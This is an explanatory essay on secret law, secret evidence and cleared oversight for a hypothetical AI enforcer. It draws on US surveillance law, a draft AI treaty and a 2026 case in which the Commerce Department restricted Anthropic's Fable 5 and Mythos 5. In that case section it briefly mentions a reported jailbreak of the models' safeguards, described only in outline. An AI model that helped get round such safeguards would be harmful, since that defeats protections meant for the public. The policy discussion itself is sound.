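# Secret Law and Security-Cleared Oversight of AI Enforcement

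## What are secret law, secret evidence and cleared oversight?

Secret law is a binding rule, or an authoritative interpretation of one, that the people it governs may not read. Secret evidence consists of facts that an authority uses to justify a decision against someone who may not see them, even if the rule is public. Governments that rely on either usually let a few trusted outsiders examine the hidden material on everyone else's behalf. These people or bodies, called cleared overseers, include judges, lawyers, legislators and inspectors. Most of the vocabulary comes from surveillance and counter-terrorism, and much of it is American. The same arrangement is an obvious candidate for any authority that polices advanced AI with the help of intelligence agencies.

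No global authority has the power to inspect, restrict or stop AI development. Suppose one did, and call it the enforcer. It orders a data centre to halt a training run, the long computation that produces a new AI model. When the company running the data centre asks why, the enforcer replies that the reason is classified. The enforcer could be withholding a rule the company has never seen, or facts about the company. In other cases, it might hide that it had acted at all.

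### The rule, the facts and the action

The enforcer may have an unpublished internal directive that tells its staff to stop any run that uses more than a certain amount of computing power. *Secret Law* (Manes 2018), a study of the practice in the US executive branch, counts as law any rule of general application that the relevant officials treat as binding on their own conduct. This can include a memo or a staff manual, but not a specific order to carry out one particular act. On that definition, the directive is law, but the halt order sent to the data centre is not. *The New Era of Secret Law* (Goitein 2016), a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, uses much the same test. The pronouncement must be binding and must set a standard for future conduct, even if it ends up governing only a single case.

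When the rule is secret, the company cannot tell whether it broke the rule, whether the enforcer stayed within its own powers, or what to do differently next time. Manes contrasts this with a traffic stop, where a driver can in principle find out what the officer may demand and what happens if she refuses. People outside the company cannot see what powers the enforcer believes it has, so they cannot ask their governments to narrow them. Because a directive is general, the same lack of information affects every other company that trains models.

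A rule remains secret law when only a few trusted people have seen it. Manes counts a classified court opinion as secret law even when the government has shared it with security-cleared lawyers at the telephone companies that must carry out the surveillance, because those lawyers are not allowed to pass it on. Goitein also applies the term to a law that only some members of Congress have read. So the directive would remain secret law even if the enforcer let the data centre's cleared lawyer read it in a locked room.

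AI policy already has something close to secret law. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the order directs several agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, then decides which models have crossed it. Developers of covered models are to give the government access 30 days before releasing them to any other organisation, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). The standards were still classified in August, when Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) described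 a meeting between officials and the leading AI companies. Developers therefore know that a threshold exists but cannot look up what it is. The threshold does not bind them, because the scheme is voluntary and the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. It would become secret law for developers if a later, compulsory scheme adopted it and kept it classified.

Now suppose the enforcer has published its directive in full, and the company holds a permit for a run below the limit. An informant has reported to the enforcer that the company is using twice the hardware it declared. The enforcer will not show the company the report, because that could expose its sources and methods, meaning the people, devices and techniques it uses to obtain intelligence. The report is therefore secret evidence, and the company knows what the rule forbids but not what it must rebut. The informant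 may have mistaken a hall of machines that serve existing customers for part of the training cluster. The company could probably show this with its power and network logs if it knew that the hall was the issue. The public can read the directive and argue about whether the limit is sensible, but it cannot judge whether the enforcer applied the limit correctly in this case.

Dakota Rudesill, a law professor at Ohio State University, draws this distinction between secret law and secret fact in Just Security's *It's Time to Come to Terms With Secret Law*. Manes illustrates it with search warrants. A court may seal a particular warrant so that the suspect does not learn of the search in advance, but the law governing searches stays public. Law and fact can be harder to separate when a legal opinion mixes its reasoning with the details of an operation. An agency may then say it cannot release one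 without the other, although Goitein points out that officials who expected to publish could write the two parts separately.

The action can be hidden too. The data centre that received the halt order knows about it, but the enforcer could forbid the company to mention it, and then nobody outside would know to ask. The enforcer could also act without the company noticing, for example by copying its network traffic or persuading a chip supplier to delay a delivery. The company would then not know to complain, however weak the evidence or dubious the rule. Goitein describes how the authorities in an ordinary US criminal investigation must eventually notify the person they searched, who can then challenge the search in court, while surveillance orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act almost always stay secret permanently.

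Rudesill's essay in Just Security calls a secret shallow when outsiders know that it exists but not what it contains, and deep when they do not know that it exists. If outsiders are told "We stopped this run for classified reasons", those reasons are a shallow secret, as is the American threshold for covered models. An unannounced tap on the data centre's network would be a deep secret. Rules can also be deep secrets, since an agency can write itself a directive without telling anyone.

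### Classification, clearance and access to a file

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets three levels of classification in the United States. Officials mark information Confidential if its unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. Only the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials to whom they delegate the power may first classify information, and they must be able to identify or describe the damage. The information must also fall into one of eight listed categories, among them intelligence sources and methods and material from foreign governments. The order forbids classifying information to conceal violations of law or to spare an agency embarrassment.

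A security clearance is a finding that a person is eligible for access to classified information. *Access to Classified Information*, a separate US order on who may hold a clearance, makes eligibility depend on an investigation of the employee's background. A clearance alone does not give its holder access to every file up to its level. Under the Obama administration's order, the person must also have signed a nondisclosure agreement and have a need-to-know. A need-to-know is a determination within the executive branch that this person requires particular information to perform or assist in a lawful government function. An outsider who wants to check an agency may therefore be thoroughly vetted and still depend on the executive's view of what information the job requires.

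Some material has further access restrictions, loosely called a compartment and formally named a special access program in the order. A handful of senior officials can create one, either because a statute requires it or after finding that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal access rules for its classification level are not enough. The number of people with access is supposed to be reasonably small. Under another rule, originator control, whoever supplied a piece of intelligence decides who else may see it. Within the US government, this rule applies only if the agency that produced the material has marked it as needing prior permission. Otherwise, one agency may normally pass another's material to a third whose staff meet the access conditions.

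Each of these layers can keep evidence from a reviewer who holds the highest clearance. Suppose the enforcer's member states appoint a retired judge with that clearance to review halt orders, under rules like the American ones. She asks for the data-centre file, but an official decides that she can do her job with a two-page summary and so has no need-to-know for the informant's report. She objects successfully, but the report belongs to a compartment to which nobody has admitted her. After gaining admission, she learns that the report came from a national intelligence service that has reserved the right to approve each new reader, so she still has not read any of the evidence.

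The last of those obstacles would probably matter more to an international body than to a national one. For the purpose of sharing intelligence abroad, the American order treats an international organisation of governments like a foreign government. US officials must also protect what a foreign government supplies at least as strictly as that government does. An enforcer that relied on intelligence from its members would presumably have to meet differing conditions of this kind, and so would anyone it allowed to check its work.

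### Ex parte and in camera review

Courts may handle such material ex parte, in camera, or both. A court proceeds ex parte when it hears from only one side, usually the government. It reviews a document in camera when the judge reads it in private. The two often go together, but a hearing can be in camera without being ex parte. In a trade secrets dispute, for example, a judge might clear the public from the room while lawyers for both companies stay and argue.

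If the data-centre company sued, an in camera hearing with both sides present would keep the informant's report from the press and rival companies, but the company's lawyers could still answer it. If the hearing were also ex parte, the company would be excluded, and the judge would have only the report and the enforcer's account of it. Evidence that the court considers but one party may not see is called closed material. A court can soften the exclusion by having the company receive a gist, which is a summary that is safe to disclose. A gist might be "An informant says you are using undeclared hardware." Its usefulness depends on how much detail it keeps, and "you are in breach of your permit" would give the company almost no information.

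### Five kinds of cleared overseer

The table below shows the usual arrangement for each kind. Because powers differ between countries, the entries for a specialist court and a review board describe American bodies whose rules are public.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rules on government applications to conduct surveillance. Under the U.S. Code's *Designation of judges*, the Chief Justice publicly names 11 sitting district judges to the court from at least seven of the country's judicial circuits. They serve staggered, nonrenewable terms of up to seven years, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court and Court of Review, 1978-present*. The court mostly hears only from the government. Since 2015 it has been able to ask a panel of independent lawyers for another view, but Goitein notes that it can choose not to in any given case.

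The review board is the Information Security Oversight Office, which checks how agencies classify and protect information. A special advocate is a security-cleared lawyer who represents the interests of a party excluded from closed hearings. None of the American offices listed is a close equivalent.

| Overseer | Who appoints it | What it can see | Whom it may tell | Can it stop an action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
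| Specialist court | The Chief Justice, from sitting judges | The government's application and supporting evidence | The government and Congress; the public gets edited or summarised versions of significant opinions | Yes, by refusing the application |
| Ordinary judge | The normal process for appointing judges | What the government files privately in the case | The parties and the public, in a ruling that omits the secret parts | Yes, but only once someone sues |
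| Special advocate | Usually a government law officer | The closed material in one case | The court and the government's lawyers; the excluded party only with permission | No, but can urge the court to |
| Legislative committee | The legislature or its leaders | What the executive shares, sometimes with only a few members | Other authorised members and staff; the public hears little | Not directly; it can seek a change in the law or a cut in funds |
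| Inspector or review board | The national archivist, with the president's approval | Agencies' classification programmes, within limits | The agency's head and the president | No; it reports and recommends |

Who appoints an overseer affects the risk of capture, in which the overseer serves the interests of the body it is meant to check. Overseers also differ in when they become involved. A specialist court of the American kind rules before surveillance begins, so an enforcer under a similar court would have to persuade a judge before it could halt the training run. An ordinary judge would normally become involved only after the company had lost days or weeks of computing time, and never if the company did not know that the enforcer had acted.

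The "within limits" in the bottom row refers to substantial restrictions. The Information Security Oversight Office has a right of access to special access programs, but an agency head may limit that access to the office's director and one other employee, or to the director alone for the most sensitive programs. An agency head who thinks that showing the office a category of information would pose an exceptional risk can ask the president to deny access, and the office cannot see the information while the president decides. A separate appeals panel of senior officials from six parts of the government can overrule an agency that wants to keep a document classified. The agency head can appeal that decision to the president, and the document stays classified in the meantime.

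## Why would an AI enforcer act on evidence it cannot publish?

An enforcer could check a declared data centre with inspectors, cameras and usage records, and could show the operator most of what it found. It would need intelligence mainly to find undeclared activity, such as a hidden cluster of chips or a small team doing forbidden research. It might then withhold its evidence to protect sources and methods, to avoid spreading a dangerous technique, to avoid warning a violator, or to honour the terms on which a state had shared intelligence.

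### What each reason covers

If the enforcer publishes the informant's report on the data-centre company, the company may work out who wrote it, and removing the name may not help much. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. A description of one unusual training run could therefore point to a handful of people. Publishing intercepts is also a problem, because a company that learned which of its calls the enforcer had overheard would stop making them. The enforcer would have to withhold its listening methods, the informant's identity and any detail that few people knew. It could still name the site and the rule at issue, and publish evidence from elsewhere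 that pointed the same way, such as electricity records.

Suppose a laboratory has found a way to train a powerful model with a tenth of the usual computing power, and the enforcer orders it to stop. Publishing the method would give it to everyone else, including groups with too few chips for the enforcer to notice. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for training by a factor of about seven. But the laboratory already knows its own method, so the enforcer could show it the whole technical case and tell the public everything except how the method works. The enforcer could likewise withhold the details of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, from the public, but the developer has to see them to fix the fault.

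An enforcer may also keep a rule secret for fear that publishing it would spread the technique it restricts. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an international technical body would classify restricted research as either controlled or prohibited. A precise list of prohibited methods might show anyone who wanted to try them what to study. The treaty article that sets up this classification leaves open whether the list would be public.

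Secrecy meant to avoid warning a violator should be temporary. If the enforcer announces that it suspects a warehouse of holding undeclared chips, the operator can move the chips or wipe the logs. The MIRI draft gives a state 24 hours to admit inspectors after the coalition calls for a surprise visit, or challenge inspection. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. Once the inspectors are inside, the enforcer can say which site it suspected and why, unless it has another reason for secrecy. It might have to wait longer if the warehouse belongs to a network whose other sites it is still watching.

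By contrast, a promise of secrecy to a state that supplied intelligence could last as long as that state wished. Under originator control, which Scher and colleagues describe as commonplace in intelligence sharing, the state could forbid the enforcer to show an intercepted message even to oversight bodies. It might stop sharing intelligence if the enforcer did so anyway. The restriction would cover the message and perhaps the state's identity, but not what the enforcer's own inspectors found after following the lead.

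Several of these four reasons might apply to the order that halted the data centre's training run. But none of them normally justifies hiding the order itself, the legal power behind it, or what the company must do before it can resume.

### How proposed AI agreements use intelligence

Under the MIRI draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps a computer performs) and require approval for runs above 10²². Any cluster with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Inspectors could monitor people who followed these rules, but the coalition would rely heavily on its members' intelligence services and on whistleblowers to find people who didn't.

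The draft would give the technical body a division to receive intelligence, but would not require it to build its own spy service. Scher and colleagues argue that such a requirement would be unprecedented. They also think it is unnecessary, because governments that feared superintelligence would already have a strong motive to look for it.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that states could intercept communications, use financial intelligence to detect chip rentals or hiring, and interview researchers and people close to them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) predicts that even if chips had built-in enforcement mechanisms, states would still spy on one another's AI researchers, looking for changes in behaviour that might indicate a secret project. Such evidence is easy to misread, because a researcher who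 stops publishing and moves to another city may have joined a secret project or taken a job in finance.

Some of the evidence need not be secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes looking for hidden data centres with satellite and infrared images and with documents from their equipment suppliers. The 2026 paper on research restrictions notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, systematically analyses published scientific literature, and suggests that the practice would carry over to AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concedes that many of the ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible, but argues that physical inspections can often replace them.

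An inspection can also replace secret evidence with evidence that both sides have seen. An intercepted message might send inspectors to a warehouse, but the penalty could be based on the chips they found there. The intelligence would then be needed only to justify the visit. This is harder with forbidden research, which might involve a few people and ordinary computers and leave little physical evidence.

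### Who would review the intelligence?

Under the MIRI draft, a state that suspects a hidden site can ask for a challenge inspection "upon credible information". An Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, must approve the inspection by consensus, so either country could veto an inspection of its own territory.

A state needs less consent from others to use force. If there is "credible evidence" that anyone is building superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to, any member may take what the draft calls protective actions, including cyber sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware. These are meant as a last resort, and except in emergencies, states should try measures such as sanctions first. But they do not need the council's approval in advance. Scher and colleagues hope that the draft's short deadlines for resolving disputes would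 persuade states to wait for a ruling, and they accept that no treaty can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

The acting state must publish a statement at the outset or "as soon as security permits". The statement must explain the action's purpose, identify the activities and assets it targets, and set out the conditions for stopping. The state does not have to publish any evidence, and the draft's list of definitions does not include "credible".

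The Executive Council reviews each protective action afterwards to decide whether it was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted. If the United States carried out a strike, it would be one of the two reviewers. The draft requires consensus for all "proactive" council decisions. If a finding of misconduct counts as one, the United States could block a finding against itself. In a dispute, the council can ask the technical body to hold closed technical sessions. The articles on inspections, disputes and protective actions do not assign a court, special advocate or other independent person to examine the intelligence. Only states can start the dispute procedure, so a company whose chips had been seized would have to persuade its government to complain.

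Scher and colleagues consider whether their plan could enable authoritarian abuse. They argue that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more dangerously. They suggest that narrow legal authority, multilateral controls and transparency measures would reduce the risk where the plan expanded a government's powers at home. These suggestions don't specify who would check a classified accusation.

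The draft also makes it hard to keep a promise of confidentiality to a state that supplies intelligence. The technical body must pass everything it receives to both the United States and China, without filtering. If Japan told the body about a hidden Chinese cluster, China would get the report. The same article requires the body to protect whistleblowers' identities but does not explain how it can do both. States might keep their best intelligence to themselves, and could then act alone on evidence that no shared institution had seen.

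### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 directive

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to two commercial AI models without publishing its reasons. Both were made by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) describes Fable 5 as the first public version of the company's Mythos class of models, with safeguards to contain its hacking abilities. Anthropic released it early that month. According to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, a researcher at Amazon then reported a jailbreak that might help attackers, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about it.

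At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national, abroad or inside the United States, access to Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos 5. The letter was an "is informed" notice. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security can use such a notice to tell one company, in confidence, that it needs a licence to export something. The Miami Herald reported that the department threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance in the letter.

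The restriction applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time (Office of Sen. Schiff, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026), so it switched off both models for every customer worldwide.

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, that the letter "did not provide specific details" of the national security concern. Officials had given it only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic had reviewed a report it believed was the basis of the directive, and a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same, and that recalling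 models over a narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but said it should do so through a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts.

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that the department cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but restricted foreign nationals of every country. The department also did not explain in the letter which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

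Two days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026) lists their questions about the department's legal authority, its technical evaluations, its review of the decision, and the criteria for restoring access.

The government relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, after his department had evaluated "diversion risks" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had pledged to deter and address security risks and had agreed to work with the government on standards for future models. Ghaffary and Eastland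 report that the key was convincing White House officials that the company could limit attempts to get round the safeguards.

The fullest official defence came in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, testified to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs. S&P Global (2026) reported that the directive had not gone through an interagency review and that Kessler said none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but the bureau does not need their formal approval for an "is informed" letter. When Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about the report that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House, Kessler would not confirm or deny it. He said the directive "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. He added that another part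 of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, carries out the government's own assessments of frontier models.

An enforcer may also have reason to act before the evidence is complete. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that a government cannot take back a capability once it has spread, so waiting for proof that a model offers attackers something new may mean acting too late. On that view, Anthropic's point about GPT-5.5 matters less, because a dangerous capability remains dangerous when a competitor also sells it. Hoefer also gives the opposing argument that restricting what is already widely available burdens American companies and their allies while denying little to a determined adversary.

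### Was the evidence classified?

Officials may withhold their grounds for acting even when none of the evidence is classified. An "is informed" letter is confidential by design, and officials may also stay silent because they acted hastily or have a weak case.

The best-documented evidence is the jailbreak finding by Amazon's researchers. Anthropic was able to examine a report of it, but the finding's meaning is disputed. Hoefer mentions a security researcher who saw the underlying work and regarded it as defensive research, not a jailbreak. The government's evaluation is harder to judge because Kessler's reported testimony gives its existence and conclusion but no findings.

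According to a report that Hoefer describes as single-sourced, officials also feared that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. This concern would fit classified intelligence more naturally than the earlier claims. Anthropic says the government never raised it with the company. Outsiders cannot tell whether the report is right. If it is, officials may have been protecting an intelligence source while the company was answering the wrong accusation. Otherwise, the public record contains little to suggest that secret intelligence was involved.

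Of the four reasons for secrecy, the risk of spreading a technique fits the known facts best. That risk would have justified keeping the details of the jailbreak from the public, but not from Anthropic, which needed them to repair its safeguards. The department could also have explained which military-intelligence uses it feared, and published the conditions for restoring access, without spreading the technique.

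Because the Commerce Department published no explanation, outsiders could also suspect its motives. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had moved to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a failed contract renegotiation, and the company sued the Pentagon. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) treats the June controls as a continuation of the administration's dispute with the company. That history does not show that the Commerce Department acted out of hostility, but an explanation would have given outsiders some way to check.

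### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump appointed Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new federal AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). The group is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others.

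These tasks do not make the force an enforcer. But Clayton also oversees the US intelligence agencies, so if the force later gained a say in restricting models, he would be responsible for both the agencies supplying the evidence and the policy relying on it. He has called superintelligence a national security issue and opposes a pause in developing it.

According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, the force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the federal government's role. Counted from the announcement, the deadline is about 1 February 2027. By 7 October, three days after the announcement, press coverage had described the force's membership and assignment but no action it had taken.

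## Can a rule bind people who are not allowed to read it?

A secret rule can bind people in the sense that it can be enforced against them. If the enforcer's staff stop every training run above an unpublished limit, the data-centre company cannot complete a larger run, whether or not it has seen the limit. Legal and political philosophers ask whether the company would also have a duty to obey the rule, and whether the enforcer could fairly punish a breach.

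### Arguments against secret law

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that law must be public because its purpose is to guide conduct through rules, and people cannot follow a rule they don't know. A secret rule therefore cannot guide the people it governs. If the enforcer hides its computing limit, a company that wants to comply has to guess what the limit is. It might stay far below the limit and give up legitimate work, or cross it without knowing.

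This shows that a secret rule is defective, but not that it isn't law. Grant (2007), in *Promulgation and the law*, defends the view that laws are by nature things people can know, and distinguishes it from the views of Fuller and H. L. A. Hart. Celano, in *Publicity and the Rule of Law*, treats publicity as part of an ideal that other considerations can sometimes outweigh.

Celano also argues that it is normally unjust to punish someone for breaking a rule they did not know and could not reasonably have discovered. People may be able to work out for themselves that cruelty is wrong, but they cannot deduce a computing limit that an official has chosen, so someone has to tell them. Punishing a company that never had the chance to learn the limit would treat its managers as if they could not make informed choices. On this argument, the enforcer could still order the company to stop, since the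 company would then know what it had to do, but could not fairly fine it for what it did before the order arrived.

Suppose the enforcer instead sends each company its limit in a sealed envelope. Every company can now comply, but Celano thinks many people would still deny that the law was public. He proposes that a law is public only when it is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A company that knew only its own limit could not tell whether a rival had received a more generous one.

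Immanuel Kant proposed a different test in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). An action that affects other people's rights is wrong if the person acting could not announce the principle behind it without defeating its purpose or provoking general resistance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes this as hypothetical publicity, because the test doesn't require anyone to actually announce the principle. The enforcer could announce that it will act on tips from reliable informants without naming them, but not that it will halt the rivals of its largest members' companies and call the reasons classified. Kant warned that passing the test does not make a principle just, because someone with overwhelming power has no need to hide unjust plans. A global enforcer might have that much power.

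The test's result also depends on how one describes the principle. An enforcer that stops training runs above a secret threshold cannot announce the threshold itself, but it can announce that it keeps the threshold secret so that developers do not train just below it. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, rejected the test's basic assumption because he thought it could be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly.

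In "Secret Law and the Value of Publicity" (2009), the philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that secret law deprives citizens of their part in making the law. A democratic government claims to legislate in its citizens' name, which makes sense only if they can find out what the law is and press for changes. Officials who hide the law are ruling on their own authority, even if the hidden rule is sensible. This argument covers people who will never own a data centre, whereas Fuller's mainly protects those who have to follow the rule.

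A public rule may be so technical that hardly anyone reads it. In *Secret Law Revisited*, Nelson (2019) replies to Kutz that law that is merely obscure is not secret and not necessarily a problem. Obscurity becomes a problem when it defeats citizens' interest in being informed. An enforcer could therefore publish a long annex on how to count computing operations without wronging people who don't read it.

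Kutz's argument is harder to apply to a global body than to a national one. The world has no electorate, so people could claim authorship of the enforcer's rules only through the governments that signed its treaty. In a country without free elections, people might have little authorship for secrecy to take away. The arguments from guidance and fair punishment do not depend on democracy, so they would apply to companies there too.

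### Can a few informed officials make it public enough?

Christopher Donesa was chief counsel of the US House of Representatives' intelligence committee from 2004 to 2013. In *Is "Secret Law" Really Either* (2014), he defends the secret reading of Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act under which the National Security Agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk, arguing that the authority for the programme was neither secret nor lawless.

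Donesa says the law behind the programme was not secret, because Congress had published the statute and passed it without a secret session or a classified annex, and its wording was arguably broad enough to cover the programme. He argues that the programme was lawful because the Constitution lets each house of Congress set its own procedures and keep parts of its record secret. The House had used that power to give its intelligence committee exclusive responsibility for studying the agencies' sources and methods. Its rules barred committee members from passing classified details to other members of Congress. "Certain portions" of all three branches knew about the programme and, in his view, approved it as the rules required.

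Donesa also points out that legislators often vote for broad language without foreseeing how it will be used. A week after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress authorised force against those responsible. Presidents have since cited that authorisation to justify operations in countries including Yemen, Somalia and the Philippines. The 2010 health-care law caused a similar dispute over whether congressional staff had to buy insurance under it.

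But anyone could read the health-care rule and argue about it. McNeal, in *Reforming the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's Interpretive Secrecy Problem*, objects that the interpretation of the surveillance statute was far broader than its text, and that the government argued for it in secret. He says members of Congress did not learn of it while debating the law's renewal. Donesa replies that the Justice Department had prepared letters for all members to read, though some complained they never saw them.

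An ordinary reader could not have learned from the statute what the government thought it allowed, so the interpretation was secret law even if Donesa is right that the proper institutions approved the programme. Donesa concedes that the secrecy made the programme politically harder to renew once the public found out.

His defence would also need some changes before an international enforcer could use it. Congress gets its power to keep secrets from a constitution, and voters can remove its members. A treaty would have to specify who could approve a secret interpretation on everyone else's behalf, and who could dismiss them.

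### Rules meant only for officials

Fuller himself allowed some secret legislation. *The Many Faces of Secrecy* discusses his example of a legislature that secretly funds research into a new military weapon. Citizens do not need to read that law to obey it, because it does not regulate their behaviour. The paper takes Fuller to mean that even this was justified only in something close to an emergency.

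Other defenders of secrecy extend the point to any instruction that governs only officials. The legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen illustrated the idea with an imagined society that has "acoustic separation", in which the public hears only the rules for its own conduct and officials hear only the rules for making decisions. If the enforcer's directive on shutting down private data centres is a rule for officials, perhaps the companies have no claim to read it.

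Suppose the published limit is 10²⁴ operations, and the directive contains three instructions:

- Inspect any site whose electricity use rises by a third in a week.
- Halt a run if the evidence makes a breach more likely than not.
- Treat any run within a fifth of the limit as if it were over.

The defence works for the electricity instruction. A company can obey the public limit without knowing what attracts inspectors, while a violator that read the instruction could raise its power use more slowly to avoid inspection.

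The instruction about runs near the limit is written for staff, but it lowers the limit for everyone. A company that trained at 90% of the published figure would be obeying the rule it had read and would still lose the run.

The standard of proof is harder to classify. A company can stay below 10²⁴ operations without knowing the standard. But informants and sensors make mistakes, and the standard affects how often the enforcer halts innocent companies. A company would also need to know it to argue that one informant's word was not enough. Publishing the words "more likely than not" would give a violator little help, since they would not reveal what evidence the enforcer held. Police forces likewise keep patrol routes secret, although the legal standard for an arrest is public. The enforcer should therefore publish the standard, even though only its staff apply it.

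Governments have kept secret some rules for officials that gravely affected other people. In *Government in secret* (Los Angeles Times), Senator Russ Feingold described a classified memorandum that served as the Bush administration's law on torture for nine months in 2003. The memorandum was advice to officials, but it determined what they could do to prisoners. A former head of US classification policy testified that it should never have been classified.

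### When is secrecy itself publicly approved?

The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson accept that some policies work only in secret. They argue that such secrecy is acceptable if the decision to keep the secret was made publicly. A city council can debate whether its police may use unmarked cars without publishing the number plates. The enforcer's member states could likewise debate openly whether it may hide the signs that prompt surprise inspections.

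Their view is more demanding than Kant's test if it requires an actual public decision. *People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* finds a weaker idea in some of Thompson's remarks, that citizens might consent to a secret policy if they had the opportunity. An enforcer could claim such imagined consent for almost anything. The classified American threshold for "covered frontier models" falls between an actual public decision and imagined consent. The public knows that the government chose to classify it, but the government made that choice through an executive order rather than a vote in Congress.

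Even in a real vote, voters might approve "secrets necessary for enforcement" without any idea of what that would include. Someone with access to the secrets would then have to check that each one belonged in the approved class. The political theorist Rahul Sagar questions how much such approval is worth when the public cannot verify it.

In *Legal Secrets* (1988), the legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele distinguished deep secrets, which outsiders do not know exist, from shallow ones. David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, places every government secret on a scale between the two in *Deep Secrecy* (2010). He measures a secret's depth by how many people know of it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it.

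If six people in the enforcement division wrote the shutdown directive and told nobody, it would be a very deep secret. Telling fifty colleagues in the same division would make it only a little shallower, because they would probably share the same assumptions. Telling a judge and several rival governments would reduce the secrecy more. If the enforcer also announced that the directive existed and when it would release the text, outsiders could at least demand to see it or try to limit its use. According to the National Security Archive's *What is deep secrecy* (2010), Pozen favours disclosing secret activities in general terms, with oversight by other agencies and branches of government where possible.

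Pozen's method allows people to compare secrets without judging their contents. This helps outsiders, who cannot see the contents, but a shallow secret can still hide something unlawful. For example, the enforcer could announce that a classified directive governs emergency shutdowns, while the directive permits actions that the treaty forbids. In *Illegal Secrets*, Condon (2014) argues that the wider debate about government secrecy has not adequately settled when officials may hide their own illegal acts.

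### Secret law in all three branches

Dakota Rudesill's *Coming to Terms with Secret Law* (2015) examines the evidence and concludes that all three branches of the American government produce secret law. The abstract on beSpacific, a legal research site, describes his study of the classified documents that Congress attaches to its reports on legislation. Published laws had begun to refer to these documents much more often. At a US Senate hearing in 2008, one participant maintained that there was "no such thing" as secret law, Aftergood (2008) reported in *Secret Law Debated in Senate Hearing*.

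Donesa's own account includes an example from Congress. The public text of the intelligence authorisation act for 2013 states that the sums it provides are those in a classified schedule, which members of Congress could read but the public could not.

The executive branch's secret law includes opinions from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the government on what the law permits. Some years after Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks, the Brennan Center reported that at least 74 of the office's national security opinions from 2002 to 2009 were still classified. About 30 significant opinions of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court also remained secret. These counts are old, and officials may have released some of the opinions since.

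In a 2016 policy brief for the Scholars Strategy Network, Rudesill proposes limits on secret law. No secret law should create a crime or widen the definition of one. Congress should see all secret law, and a public notice, which he calls a "bell ringer", should announce each new piece of it. Secret laws should expire or become public after a fairly short time, such as four years. At the very least, each new administration should have to decide whether to keep them.

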